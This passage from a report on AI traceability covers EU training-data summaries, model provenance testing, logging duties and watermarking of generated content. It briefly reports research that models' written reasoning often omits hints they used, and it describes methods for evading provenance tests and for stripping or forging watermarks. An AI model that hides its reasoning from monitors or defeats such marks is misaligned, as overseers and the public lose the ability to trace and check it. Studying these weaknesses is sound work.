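Providers don't have to state on the form how much each source contributed. For the total amount of text, they tick one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The amount of training text for two models in the middle range could differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises this lack of detail. The think tank had proposed that providers give precise figures for the size and composition of datasets.

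A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. A provider that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a dataset of up to 300 billion tokens unnamed. If the 196,640 pirated books in Books3 average 100,000 words each, they come to about 20 billion words, or less than 30 billion tokens. The provider could cover a collection of that size with a general description of its smaller datasets.

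The list of domain names has a similar gap, since it covers only the largest 10%, which are unlikely to include a photographer's own website. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used a particular site, but answering is voluntary. The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the form correctly, but it will not check whether the training data included a particular book or photograph.

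The form also has a field for ancestry. A provider that modified a general-purpose model already on the EU market must name that model, link to its summary if there is one, and describe only the data added in the modification. Readers can in principle follow these links back to the original model, but the links may stop at an older parent, because models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027. Most fine-tuning also falls far below the Commission's one-third threshold for becoming a provider. In the invented lineage, the large company would have to publish a summary for Base, but the university and the hobbyist probably wouldn't have to publish anything.

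### Grades for the published summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) carried out the first audit in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They broke the form into 242 items, scored each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gave more weight to the important ones. The transparency grade measures how clear, complete, consistent and correct a summary is, and the usefulness grade measures whether people can find, understand and act on it.

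In January 2026, researchers found no training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers, which scored between 82.5% and 92.9% for transparency, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which scored 33.3%. In response to whether Phi-4's training had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Because Phi-4 came out in December 2024, its summary is not due until 2027, so the low score doesn't show a breach.

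The numbers grew once the Commission could impose fines. On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the count in its title. The Lab is the group at Trinity College Dublin where two of the audit's three authors work. Its tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 models apparently missing one. These are the grades for the 64 summaries it has assessed:

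| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or A+ | 6 | 7 |
| B or B+ | 9 | 4 |
| C or C+ | 46 | 26 |
| D or D+ | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

All the assessed training-content summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The best grades mostly went to small European developers such as Pleias and the Swiss team behind Apertus. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus v1.5 starts with a version number, the date of the last update and a contact address, which are the details an investigator would need first.

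In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of much of the web, but not which version. A publisher therefore cannot check whether that version contained its pages. Website owners need to know a crawler's name to block it, but some providers, including Mistral, did not name theirs. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it did. Several summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

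The grades are a better guide to how informative a summary is than to whether it is legal, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory to reward providers for volunteering information. One person scored each of the first five summaries and another checked the result, so none of the five received two independent scores. The graders had the summaries but not the training data, so an A doesn't prove that a summary is true. Providers can also get a high grade more easily for a model trained only on licensed data, because the form requires so little information about such data. Bria AI, whose image models use only licensed data, received an A for usefulness in the first audit.

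The count of 46 missing summaries is preliminary too. It includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not need a full summary of its own if OpenAI built it from GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one. But the tracker lists no models at all from Alibaba or Moonshot, so the true number could be higher. Four of IBM's models are on the missing list even though IBM had the highest score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a company can evidently disclose a lot about its models without completing this form.

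Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had in August contacted developers whose summaries were missing.

Some researchers doubt that better summaries would achieve much alone. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares such policies to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) objects that a list of contents leaves out the practices, standards and reasoning behind a dataset. In the invented lineage, a summary might show that Base was trained on health forums, but not why the company thought the posts were suitable or who decided to keep the medical records. That is a good reason to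 ask for more than a summary, but a rights holder who wants to know whether a company copied a website mainly needs the list of domains, which the law already requires.

### Repository metadata and bills of materials

Software can trace a model's datasets and ancestors through the dataset and base-model fields in the headers of Hugging Face model cards, but only where developers have filled them in. Even then, a dataset name may not match any dataset on the site. In their 2026 audit of permissive licences, Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from the headers and could match only 10,193. Many names were incomplete, often because the developer had left out the organisation that published the dataset. They started with 152,246 models, comprising those with at least one like and their ancestors, and could link 39,942 (26%) to a dataset, either directly or through an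 ancestor.

Most people who build on these models do not trace their lineage by hand beyond the immediate parent either. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, which also covered 95 GitHub developers who use models from Hugging Face, 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users said they did. The main obstacles were information scattered across several sites and undocumented base models. Both groups rely more on testing their own model's behaviour than on tracing dependencies when they learn of a flaw in a parent model. Testing can reveal a bias, but it would be a poor way to find out whether PatientTalk's medical records were in the training data.

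An AI bill of materials puts this information in one machine-readable file. The idea comes from software, where companies list the components in each product so they can quickly find every product with a faulty one. The two dominant formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX 3.0, which the Linux Foundation published in 2024, has separate sections for models and datasets, and standard terms for the links between them, such as "trained on". CycloneDX, from the software security non-profit OWASP, treats a model as one component of a product and can include the model's ancestors and the contents of its model card.

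If everyone in the invented lineage had published such a file, a program could find all the products that depend on PatientTalk in seconds. The start-up behind the notes app would also need the files from the hobbyist, the university and the large company, because its own file might list only Medic-mini. A single missing file would interrupt the trace, just as a missing metadata field does.

Bill-of-materials formats specify what to record but assume that the information exists and is reliable. Jewitt and colleagues make the same point about licences. A tool that fills in a bill of materials from a model card will also copy the card's mistakes, and the result may look more authoritative than the card.

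### What a signature proves

Developers can protect these records and the model itself with a cryptographic signature. The publisher's software calculates a short string of characters, called a hash, from each file. The hash changes if anyone alters the file. The software then signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hashes and use the publisher's public key to check that the signature matches. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025.

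A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since someone signed them and that the signer had the secret key. If a trustworthy service has confirmed whose key it is, the user also knows who published the files. This protects against a criminal who uploads an altered model under a well-known company's name, or who changes a file on the hosting site.

A signature doesn't prove that anything in the files is true, that the model is safe, or that its developer had the right to use the data. A company could sign a model card that omits PatientTalk, and the signature would show only that the omission was the company's own. That would still help an investigator, because the company could not later claim that someone else had edited the card.

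Signatures also don't automatically link a model to its parent. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so Base's signature doesn't match Medic, the university's fine-tuned version. To record the link, the university would have to sign Medic and include Base's hash in the signed record. The resulting chain is reliable only if developers are honest, because a developer can leave out the parent and sign the model as original work. Users of a closed model can't check the weights because they never receive them.

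In May 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly advised organisations to track where the data for their AI systems come from and to use digital signatures to authenticate trusted versions.

### Testing ancestry without records

If a developer hides which model theirs was built from, the parent model's developer needs evidence from the suspect model itself. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that only requires sending prompts to the suspect model. It works because fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than the original training did, so the fine-tuned model still tends to answer like its parent.

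The test has five steps:

1. Choose a large number of short, random prompts that are hard to complete. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".
2. Send the prompts to the suspect, the alleged parent and several control models, and record the first token of each answer. The controls should do similar work to the alleged parent but have no part in the suspect's ancestry.
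3. Calculate how often the alleged parent and each control give the same token as the suspect.
4. Test whether the alleged parent agrees with the suspect more often than each control does, by more than chance would explain.
5. Report a match only if the alleged parent beats every control.

Suppose that the suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts, and with three controls on 430, 310 and 280. The closest control is nine percentage points behind. The test statistic for that comparison is

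z = (0.52 − 0.43) ÷ √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4.0

where 0.475 is the average of the two rates. If the two models were really equally similar to the suspect, a gap this large would occur about three times in 100,000. The gaps to the other controls are even larger, so the test reports a match. If the suspect had agreed with the alleged parent on only 450 prompts, the smallest gap would be two points. Chance would produce that about 18% of the time, and the test would report no match.

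Each extra comparison is another chance for a false result, so the method uses stricter limits when there are more controls. With three controls, the smallest probability must be at most 1.7%, the next at most 2.5% and the largest at most 5%.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on two collections of popular Hugging Face models, one of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and one of smaller models. In the main test, the program had to pick the parent from all the original models in the collection. Precision is the share of reported matches that were correct, and recall is the share of real parent-child pairs that the test found.

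| Prompts per model | Precision, 1–4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, smaller models | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts identifies more descendants but also produces more false accusations. With 10,000 prompts, even the two-point gap in the example would be statistically significant, although two models might differ by that much only because their developers used similar training data. When the researchers named a single suspected parent in advance, as is usual in a licence dispute, precision was close to 100%.

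The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four picked at random, it fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included many specialised models. If the alleged parent is a medical model and all the controls are general chatbots, another medical model may look like its child just because both use medical vocabulary. A company accused on the basis of such a test should ask which controls the accuser used.

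Heavy retraining can hide a model's descent from another. Composer 2 might be a difficult case, because Cursor said only about a quarter of the computing power behind it went into the base model. A developer who knows about the test could also alter the model's answers to defeat it, and Nikolić and colleagues did not try to prevent this. They tested no models above 4 billion parameters, so their accuracy figures may not hold for the much larger models at the centre of most commercial disputes. Most models in the second collection were descendants of others, so a larger share of the matches would probably be false in a search through thousands of mostly unrelated models.

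Even a correct match between two models cannot show which one came first, or whether both descend from a third, because their rate of agreement is the same in both directions. Release dates can often establish the order, but a hidden common ancestor is harder to rule out.

Newer methods use more information about the parent model. *Stemma* (2026) builds a fingerprint from the parent's next-token probabilities, which the parent's developer can see, and needs only text from the suspect model. It is meant to recognise a model even if a company runs it with different settings. But it assumes that the company does not know the specific test prompts and has not adapted the model or its interface to evade them.

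*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the parent model's training examples. If the suspect model's behaviour correlates with that order, it probably descends from the parent. Similar training data is largely not a problem, because a developer who trained independently on the same texts would have shuffled them differently. The method can also work with text alone, such as the posts of a suspected social media bot. But it requires the parent's developer to have kept a record of the training order.

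### Distillation

Helper, the last component in the invented lineage, was trained on Medic's answers and contains none of Medic's weights. Training a model on another model's output is called distillation. It can pass on the parent model's knowledge, style and mistakes, and a developer can do it with only API access to the parent.

Repository metadata rarely shows whether a model was distilled, meaning trained on another model's outputs. Hugging Face's field for a model's relationship to its base has values for fine-tuned, compressed and merged models and for adapters (small add-ons), but none for distillation. Chae and colleagues call this a hidden heritage problem because a downstream developer cannot tell whether a model's refusals or moral outlook came from another company's system. They want their proposed safety card to include such influences.

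Some developers voluntarily disclose their models' ancestry. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the output of R1, starting from the weights of Qwen and Llama models, and gave them names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. That model has two parents, Llama for its weights and R1 for much of its behaviour, so a single "base model" field would show only one of them. According to Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled models are subject to the terms of their base models as well as the MIT licence.

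The EU template does better because its section on synthetic data covers distillation and feedback from AI models. Providers must name any general-purpose model on the market that generated training data for them, and give information about other models they used, but they don't have to report a model that only cleaned or labelled the data. The section also covers only output that the provider generated or commissioned. It therefore misses cases where a model learns from another model's answers because people posted them on websites that the provider later crawled. The provider may not know which of those pages a model wrote.

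Blankvoort and colleagues found that even a careful provider could get this section wrong. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 left out the field for models on the market and listed those models in the field for models not on the market. A person would notice the mistake, but a program searching for a model's descendants might miss it.

Ancestry tests are unlikely to fill the gap. A distilled model may resemble its teacher closely enough to produce a match on the test by Nikolić and colleagues, but the match cannot show whether the developer copied the teacher's weights or only trained on its answers. Under OpenRAIL-M, the use restrictions would apply either way, because the licence treats a model trained on another's output as a derivative. The difference can decide a dispute under the MIT licence, which covers copies of the licensed material, because a distilled model may contain none.

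### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some details secret, since the choice and mixture of data can contribute a lot to a model's quality. The European Commission therefore asks providers to disclose less when the people affected already know more about how their work was used. A provider doesn't have to name publishers who licensed their work to it, because they already have a contract with it. It must disclose more about crawled websites, since their owners may not know that their content was used.

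That division is sensible, but it doesn't explain some of the omissions. Most crawlers identify themselves to every site they visit, so their names are hardly secret. Knowing which version of Common Crawl a provider used would tell competitors little about how it filtered and mixed the data. Fear of lawsuits is probably a stronger motive. The AI Accountability Lab noticed that no summary mentioned any of the data sources in current lawsuits over AI training. For example, Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summary listed no domains.

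Courts may soon decide how much weight to give to secrecy about training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI asked a federal appeals court on 18 November to overturn a decision not to suspend California's AB 2013. The court had not ruled by 28 November.

Privacy can be a reason both for and against disclosing training data. People whose medical records were in PatientTalk cannot ask to have them removed unless they know who used the dataset. But publishing the dataset's name would also help strangers find surviving copies, and publishing the data itself would do much more harm. For such datasets, it is better to give the details to a regulator or an independent auditor and publish only a general description.

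Cost seems a weaker objection for large companies than for hobbyists. Pleias and the Swiss team have far less money than OpenAI and wrote much better summaries, although their task was easier because they rely more on public data. Recording a dataset's name and version during training takes minutes, but reconstructing them years later may be impossible. The Commission therefore lets providers of models from before August 2025 state and justify gaps if the information is unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve.

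Users put little pressure on developers to keep better records. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 6.3% of users named hidden or undocumented parent models among their three main worries about reuse. Far more named exaggerated performance claims. A complete lineage mostly benefits people outside the transaction, such as patients and photographers, so a legal duty is more likely than customer demand to produce one.

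Providers could also answer questions about individual websites without publishing their full list of sources. A photographer, for example, could enter her website's address and learn whether the provider had trained on it. The Commission already recommends something similar. Providers could require proof that the person asking owns the site, which would prevent a competitor from reconstructing the list by asking about thousands of sites.

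## Operating logs and marks on generated content

Records of training data and parent models describe a model up to its release. After that, traceability depends on event logs, which a system writes automatically as it runs, and on marks that identify text, images or sound as AI output. Logs help investigators find out how a decision was made. People who come across a picture online have no access to the logs, so they need the marks.

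### Who has to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Most of the text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, lists what the logs are for. They must help people notice when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor its operation.

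The article lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches camera footage for a face. The required entries are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The developer of a recruitment tool has to work out for itself which events are relevant.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives it for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. If an employer uses a recruitment tool through the provider's website, the provider will probably hold most of the logs. If the tool sends each CV to a third company's language model, that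 company may hold part of the record, and neither article clearly requires it to keep that part.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for someone who only later suspects unfair treatment. Article 26 helps a little by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

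### Reconstructing a rejected application

Suppose that in 2028 a hospital rejects a nurse's job application after a program has ranked the applicants. She suspects that the program penalised her for taking two years off to care for a child. An investigator obtains this invented log:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Application 4471 arrives, and the program stores a hash of the CV |
| 09:14:03 | The program extracts two jobs, 2019–2023 and 2025–2028 |
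| 09:14:05 | Model version 3.2 gives a score of 41, and the pass mark is 50 |
| 09:14:05 | The program recommends rejection |
| 11:30:10 | Reviewer R7 opens a list of 60 recommended rejections |
| 11:30:52 | Reviewer R7 confirms all 60 |

The hash lets the investigator confirm that the nurse's copy of her CV is the file the program read. The second entry rules out a simple misreading of her dates. The investigator can then run version 3.2 on an altered CV that has no break but the same total experience. If the score rises to 58, the break made the difference. Filling the break with another job would be a worse test, because two more years of work could also raise the score.

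The last two entries show that the reviewer spent 42 seconds on 60 people, or 0.7 seconds each, which is too little for a meaningful check. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It wants them to record the reviewer's name and authority, what should trigger an intervention, and whom to contact when something goes wrong.

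The version number is essential, because version 3.3 might no longer penalise breaks. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide recommends giving each dataset and training run a unique identifier, so that an investigator can trace a decision back to the data behind the model. But if the tool relied on a closed model that its provider has since withdrawn, nobody outside that company can repeat the test, however good the log is.

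Even with a complete log, the investigator could not tell why the model had learned to penalise breaks, or whether the program disadvantages mothers in general. To check whether it disadvantages mothers, the investigator would need many applicants' scores and would have to know which applicants have children, which an employer normally shouldn't ask. The European Commission acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, and gives hiring as an example.

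A log can store the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, but that text does not reliably explain the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

### Logs for AI agents

An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as a search engine or an email program. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's service desk considers the existing definitions broad enough to cover them. The logging duty therefore applies to an agent that screens job applicants but not to one that books trips or writes ordinary software.

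Agents need more detailed logs because they can take dozens of steps between the first instruction and the result. Suppose the hospital replaces its ranking program with an agent that reads CVs, checks a register of nurses and sends the rejections. The agent rejects a nurse because the register returned the expired licence of another nurse with the same name. A log of inputs and outputs would contain only her CV and the rejection email.

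To find the error, the investigator needs the exact query and the answer that came back. The log should contain the answer, not just a link, because the register may change. It should also record which account the agent used and who had authorised the agent to send emails. If the agent delegated the search to a second agent, both logs need the same task identifier so that the investigator can match them.

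*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even this is not enough when people and AI share high-risk work. Current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. But many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out, so the paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction between people and the system. In the hospital, the recruiter may have assumed that the agent would flag uncertain matches, while the agent's instructions treated every match as confirmed, and each tool call would still look normal in the log.

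The practical point is convincing, but the legal claim that logs without such a record do not satisfy Article 12 is more doubtful, since the article mentions human reviewers only for biometric identification. A record of how recruiters supervise an agent also shows how they work, so an employer could use it to monitor them.

### Privacy and accountability

Logs can also be used for purposes nobody had in mind when they were made. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. Most of those users had nothing to do with the dispute. The duty to keep new conversations lasted until September.

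The privacy risk depends largely on how much content a log contains. Most entries in the nurse's case are not very sensitive. The hospital could store the CV separately, let fewer people open it and keep only its hash in the log, though the hash is useless if nobody has kept the CV.

Hopkins and colleagues' health app, which summarises doctors' visits, is a harder case. If a summary contains the wrong dosage, an investigator needs the recording or an accurate transcript to tell whether the doctor misspoke or the app made a mistake. But that is also the record a patient would least want leaked. A reasonable compromise is to log everyone who opens the recording and delete it once the time for complaints has passed. The technical entries can be kept longer, because developers need them to notice faults that appear slowly across many patients.

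### The duty to mark output

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", according to the European Commission's *Article 50*. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026) marked the later date in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* with a reminder of the fines, which have the same maximum as those for breaches of Article 53.

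The provider must also make detection possible. Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* says that a hidden mark without a way to detect it does not comply. The duty applies to whoever offers the system under their own name, even if another company trained the model. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* also excludes source code and very short sequences of characters.

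Deployers must also label deepfakes visibly, and the provider's hidden mark does not fulfil this duty. They must label AI-written text on matters of public interest too, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, 高 reports, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

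The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, turns "effective" and "robust" into specific measures. Companies that sign it promise to mark most content with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no mark. Signatories must offer a free detection tool, and by February 2027 they must make their tools work with other companies' tools.

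The marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. But the code doesn't set a maximum error rate, and companies test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The required level of performance is therefore as undefined as it is for robustness under Article 15.

The European Commission lists 95 signatories for the part of the code that covers providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, xAI and Midjourney are not on the list. They must still obey Article 50 for systems they offer in the EU, and must show in some other way that their marks are adequate.

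### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media organisations. IPTC, the standards body for news media, interprets the code's passage on richer provenance information as referring partly to C2PA. For an AI-generated picture, it works like this:

1. The image generator writes a short record that says a particular AI system made the picture, and usually when.
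2. It adds a hash of the picture, signs the record with the company's secret key, as a developer would sign a model, and attaches it to the file.
3. A viewer's software checks the hash and the signature, and looks up whether it trusts the signer.
4. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.

The software reports a problem if somebody changes the picture without adding a new record. But anyone can remove the whole record. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms discard metadata when they compress an upload. The picture then looks like any other file, so a missing record is not evidence that a photograph is real.

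### Statistical watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. For images, Google's SynthID uses one neural network to change the pixels slightly and another to recognise the pattern even after common edits. 高 reports that OpenAI combines C2PA with SynthID and has extended both to audio.

SynthID marks text by influencing the choice of words. A language model normally draws each token at random from a list of likely ones. In a simplified, one-round version of the method, the software draws two candidates and uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each a score of 0 or 1. It chooses the candidate with the higher score, or either one if they tie. A detector with the key can later recalculate the scores without access to the model.

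In ordinary text, about half the tokens score 1. In watermarked text, a choice between two different candidates scores 1 three times out of four, because only a pair of zeros produces a 0. When the next word is predictable, both candidates are often the same token and the software has no real choice. If that happens half the time, the average is

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625

A watermarked text of 200 tokens would then have about 125 ones, compared with 100 in ordinary text. The standard deviation for ordinary text is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1, so the difference is about 3.5 standard deviations.

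| Length | Ones expected with watermark | Ones expected without | Chance that ordinary text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 31 | 25 | About 1 in 26 |
| 200 tokens | 125 | 100 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 800 tokens | 500 | 400 | Less than 1 in a trillion |

The real system gets more evidence from the same text by running many rounds for each token. Short texts remain difficult, though, as do texts that allow little choice of words, such as a list of capital cities. Even one false alarm in 5,000 would be too many for a university that checks 50,000 essays, because it could wrongly suspect about ten students. The code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, as long as the results remain less reliable.

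Editing weakens the mark because each token's score also depends on the words before it, so replacing one word can change the scores of the next few. Thoroughly paraphrasing the text, or translating it into another language and back, may remove most of the evidence.

Critics also worry that watermarks make writing worse. When Google tested SynthID on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked responses about equally. Anthropic faced the same criticism in August 2026 after announcing a watermark for future Claude models. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the threshold is 200 tokens.

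Claude's watermark carries no information about the user, so it can indicate that Claude probably helped write a text but not who asked for it. This protects privacy, but it makes the mark much more useful for transparency than for accountability. If someone used Claude to write a defamatory article, the victim would still have to find the author by other means.

### Detection and adoption in practice

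In a 2023 study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked people to paraphrase watermarked text. A detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise the watermark, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. The watermark's design predates SynthID, but the result suggests that paraphrased text may still be detectable if it is as long as an essay rather than a paragraph.

Image watermarks are vulnerable to more deliberate attacks. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that their UnMarker tool removed SynthID from 79% of the images they tested, a result Google disputed. Attackers can also forge marks. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that someone could learn to imitate several text watermarks for less than $50 by querying a model. A forger could then make a person's writing look machine-made.

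Most companies did not adequately mark their output before the law required them to. *Missing the Mark* (2025), by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marks in 38% and visible deepfake labels in 18%. The transition for older systems ended only on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know how much the law has changed marking practices.

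Marks also have little effect if platforms ignore them. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it did so in the description. In an audit of 516 AI-generated posts that year, the publication Indicator found that platforms had labelled about 30%.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) only encourage platforms to preserve marks on generated content, because a platform that merely distributes other people's content is not a deployer.

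### China's labelling rules

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms a much larger role.

| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Deployers label deepfakes and some text | Providers label content that could confuse the public, and users declare AI content when they post it |
| Hidden mark | Providers must use one, and the code asks for metadata and a watermark | Providers must add metadata, and the government encourages watermarks |
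| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must check metadata and warn viewers |
| Removing marks | Signatories forbid it in their terms or, for open-source systems, advise against it | Illegal for anyone who does so maliciously |

A Chinese platform that finds metadata marking content as AI-generated must tell viewers that it is. If the platform finds no such metadata but the user declares the content as AI-generated, it must tell viewers that the content may be. If it has neither but detects signs of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected. These three levels show the strength of the evidence better than a yes or no, although a false "suspected" label could still damage a photographer's reputation.

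The Chinese rules also connect marks with logs. A user can ask a provider for content without a visible label, but the provider must keep information about that user for at least six months. The metadata must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Together with the provider's records, this metadata could let the authorities trace an image to an account. This would help a victim of fraud, but it could also expose someone who had made a satirical picture of an official. Anthropic's watermark could not be used to trace content to an account.

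### Why open-weight models are the hard case

Logs and marks depend on the software that runs a model, so the user of an open-weight model can choose a program that keeps no logs and adds no marks. The original code for Stable Diffusion added an invisible watermark to each image, but users could switch it off by deleting one line.

The law does not fully close this gap. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that Article 50 covers AI systems, not models, so the Commission only encourages model providers to build in marks. Someone who turns an open model into a public image generator must mark its output, and the law firm William Fry notes that a free and open-source licence provides no exemption. This could affect many hobbyists. Hugging Face had about 1.46 million small applications, called Spaces, in September 2026, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that some of them may count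 as AI systems under the Act. But a person who runs a model at home for private purposes is neither a provider nor a deployer, even if they post a deepfake on social media.

A company that builds a recruitment tool on an open-weight model still has to keep logs, because the duty applies to the high-risk system whatever model it contains. Difficulties arise mainly with people who have no reason to comply.

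Developers can try to train the watermark into the weights, so that it appears whatever software runs the model. Meta researchers did this for images in 2023 with a method called Stable Signature, and others have done it for text. But later studies found that further training can remove such marks. Signing metadata on a user's computer is also risky, because the program must contain a secret key, which the user could extract and use to label a genuine photograph as AI-generated. The EU code accepts that companies may be unable to protect keys in local use.

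The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) criticised a draft of the code for doing nothing to hinder people who spread disinformation with open models. It proposed that base model developers add marks during training, that those who fine-tune a model preserve them where possible, and that hosting sites make sure the models they distribute keep or add marks. The final code encourages model providers to build in watermarks but doesn't require them to. Duties for hosting sites would probably help most, since few people train their own models and many download popular ones.

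Another approach is to mark genuine content. Some cameras can sign photographs with C2PA as they take them, which works even if people who run open models don't cooperate. A newspaper could ask for such a signature before it publishes a picture from a war zone. But most genuine photographs will lack one for years, and a witness with an old phone should not lose credibility for that reason.

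## What the three instruments together leave uncovered

Model cards, licences and records are most likely to fail together when several parties adapt an open-weight model, because each party controls only part of the result. This can happen even if nobody intends harm, as in the following invented case.

### A fine-tuned model in a pharmacy

A large company releases Heron, an open-weight language model, under OpenRAIL-M, which forbids medical advice. According to Heron's model card, the model refused 95% of the unsafe requests in a standard test. A four-person firm fine-tunes Heron on 15,000 customer-service conversations so that it answers questions itself instead of referring people elsewhere. The firm publishes the new model as Heron-Helpdesk, names Heron as the base model, copies the safety section from Heron's card and lists the licence as Apache 2.0.

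An online pharmacy builds a chat assistant on Heron-Helpdesk. A customer with flu asks whether she can take two cold remedies together, both of which contain paracetamol. Heron would usually have told her to ask a pharmacist, but the assistant tells her the combination is fine. She suffers liver damage. She complains ten weeks later, but the pharmacy deletes all conversations after 30 days to protect its customers' privacy.

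| Principle | Model card | Licence | Records | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The base model and the training method | Terms of use, but the wrong ones | A public summary of Heron's training data | Any warning to the customer about medical questions |
| Robustness | Heron's score from before the fine-tuning | Nothing, since it excludes any warranty | The version of the model | A test of Heron-Helpdesk, and a score it has to reach |
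| Safety | A general warning about harmful content | A ban on medical advice, which the firm dropped | The conversation, until the pharmacy deleted it | Someone with the duty and the power to stop the next injury |
| Accountability | A contact address | A clause making users responsible for output | Evidence of who built what | Someone who must investigate and pay |

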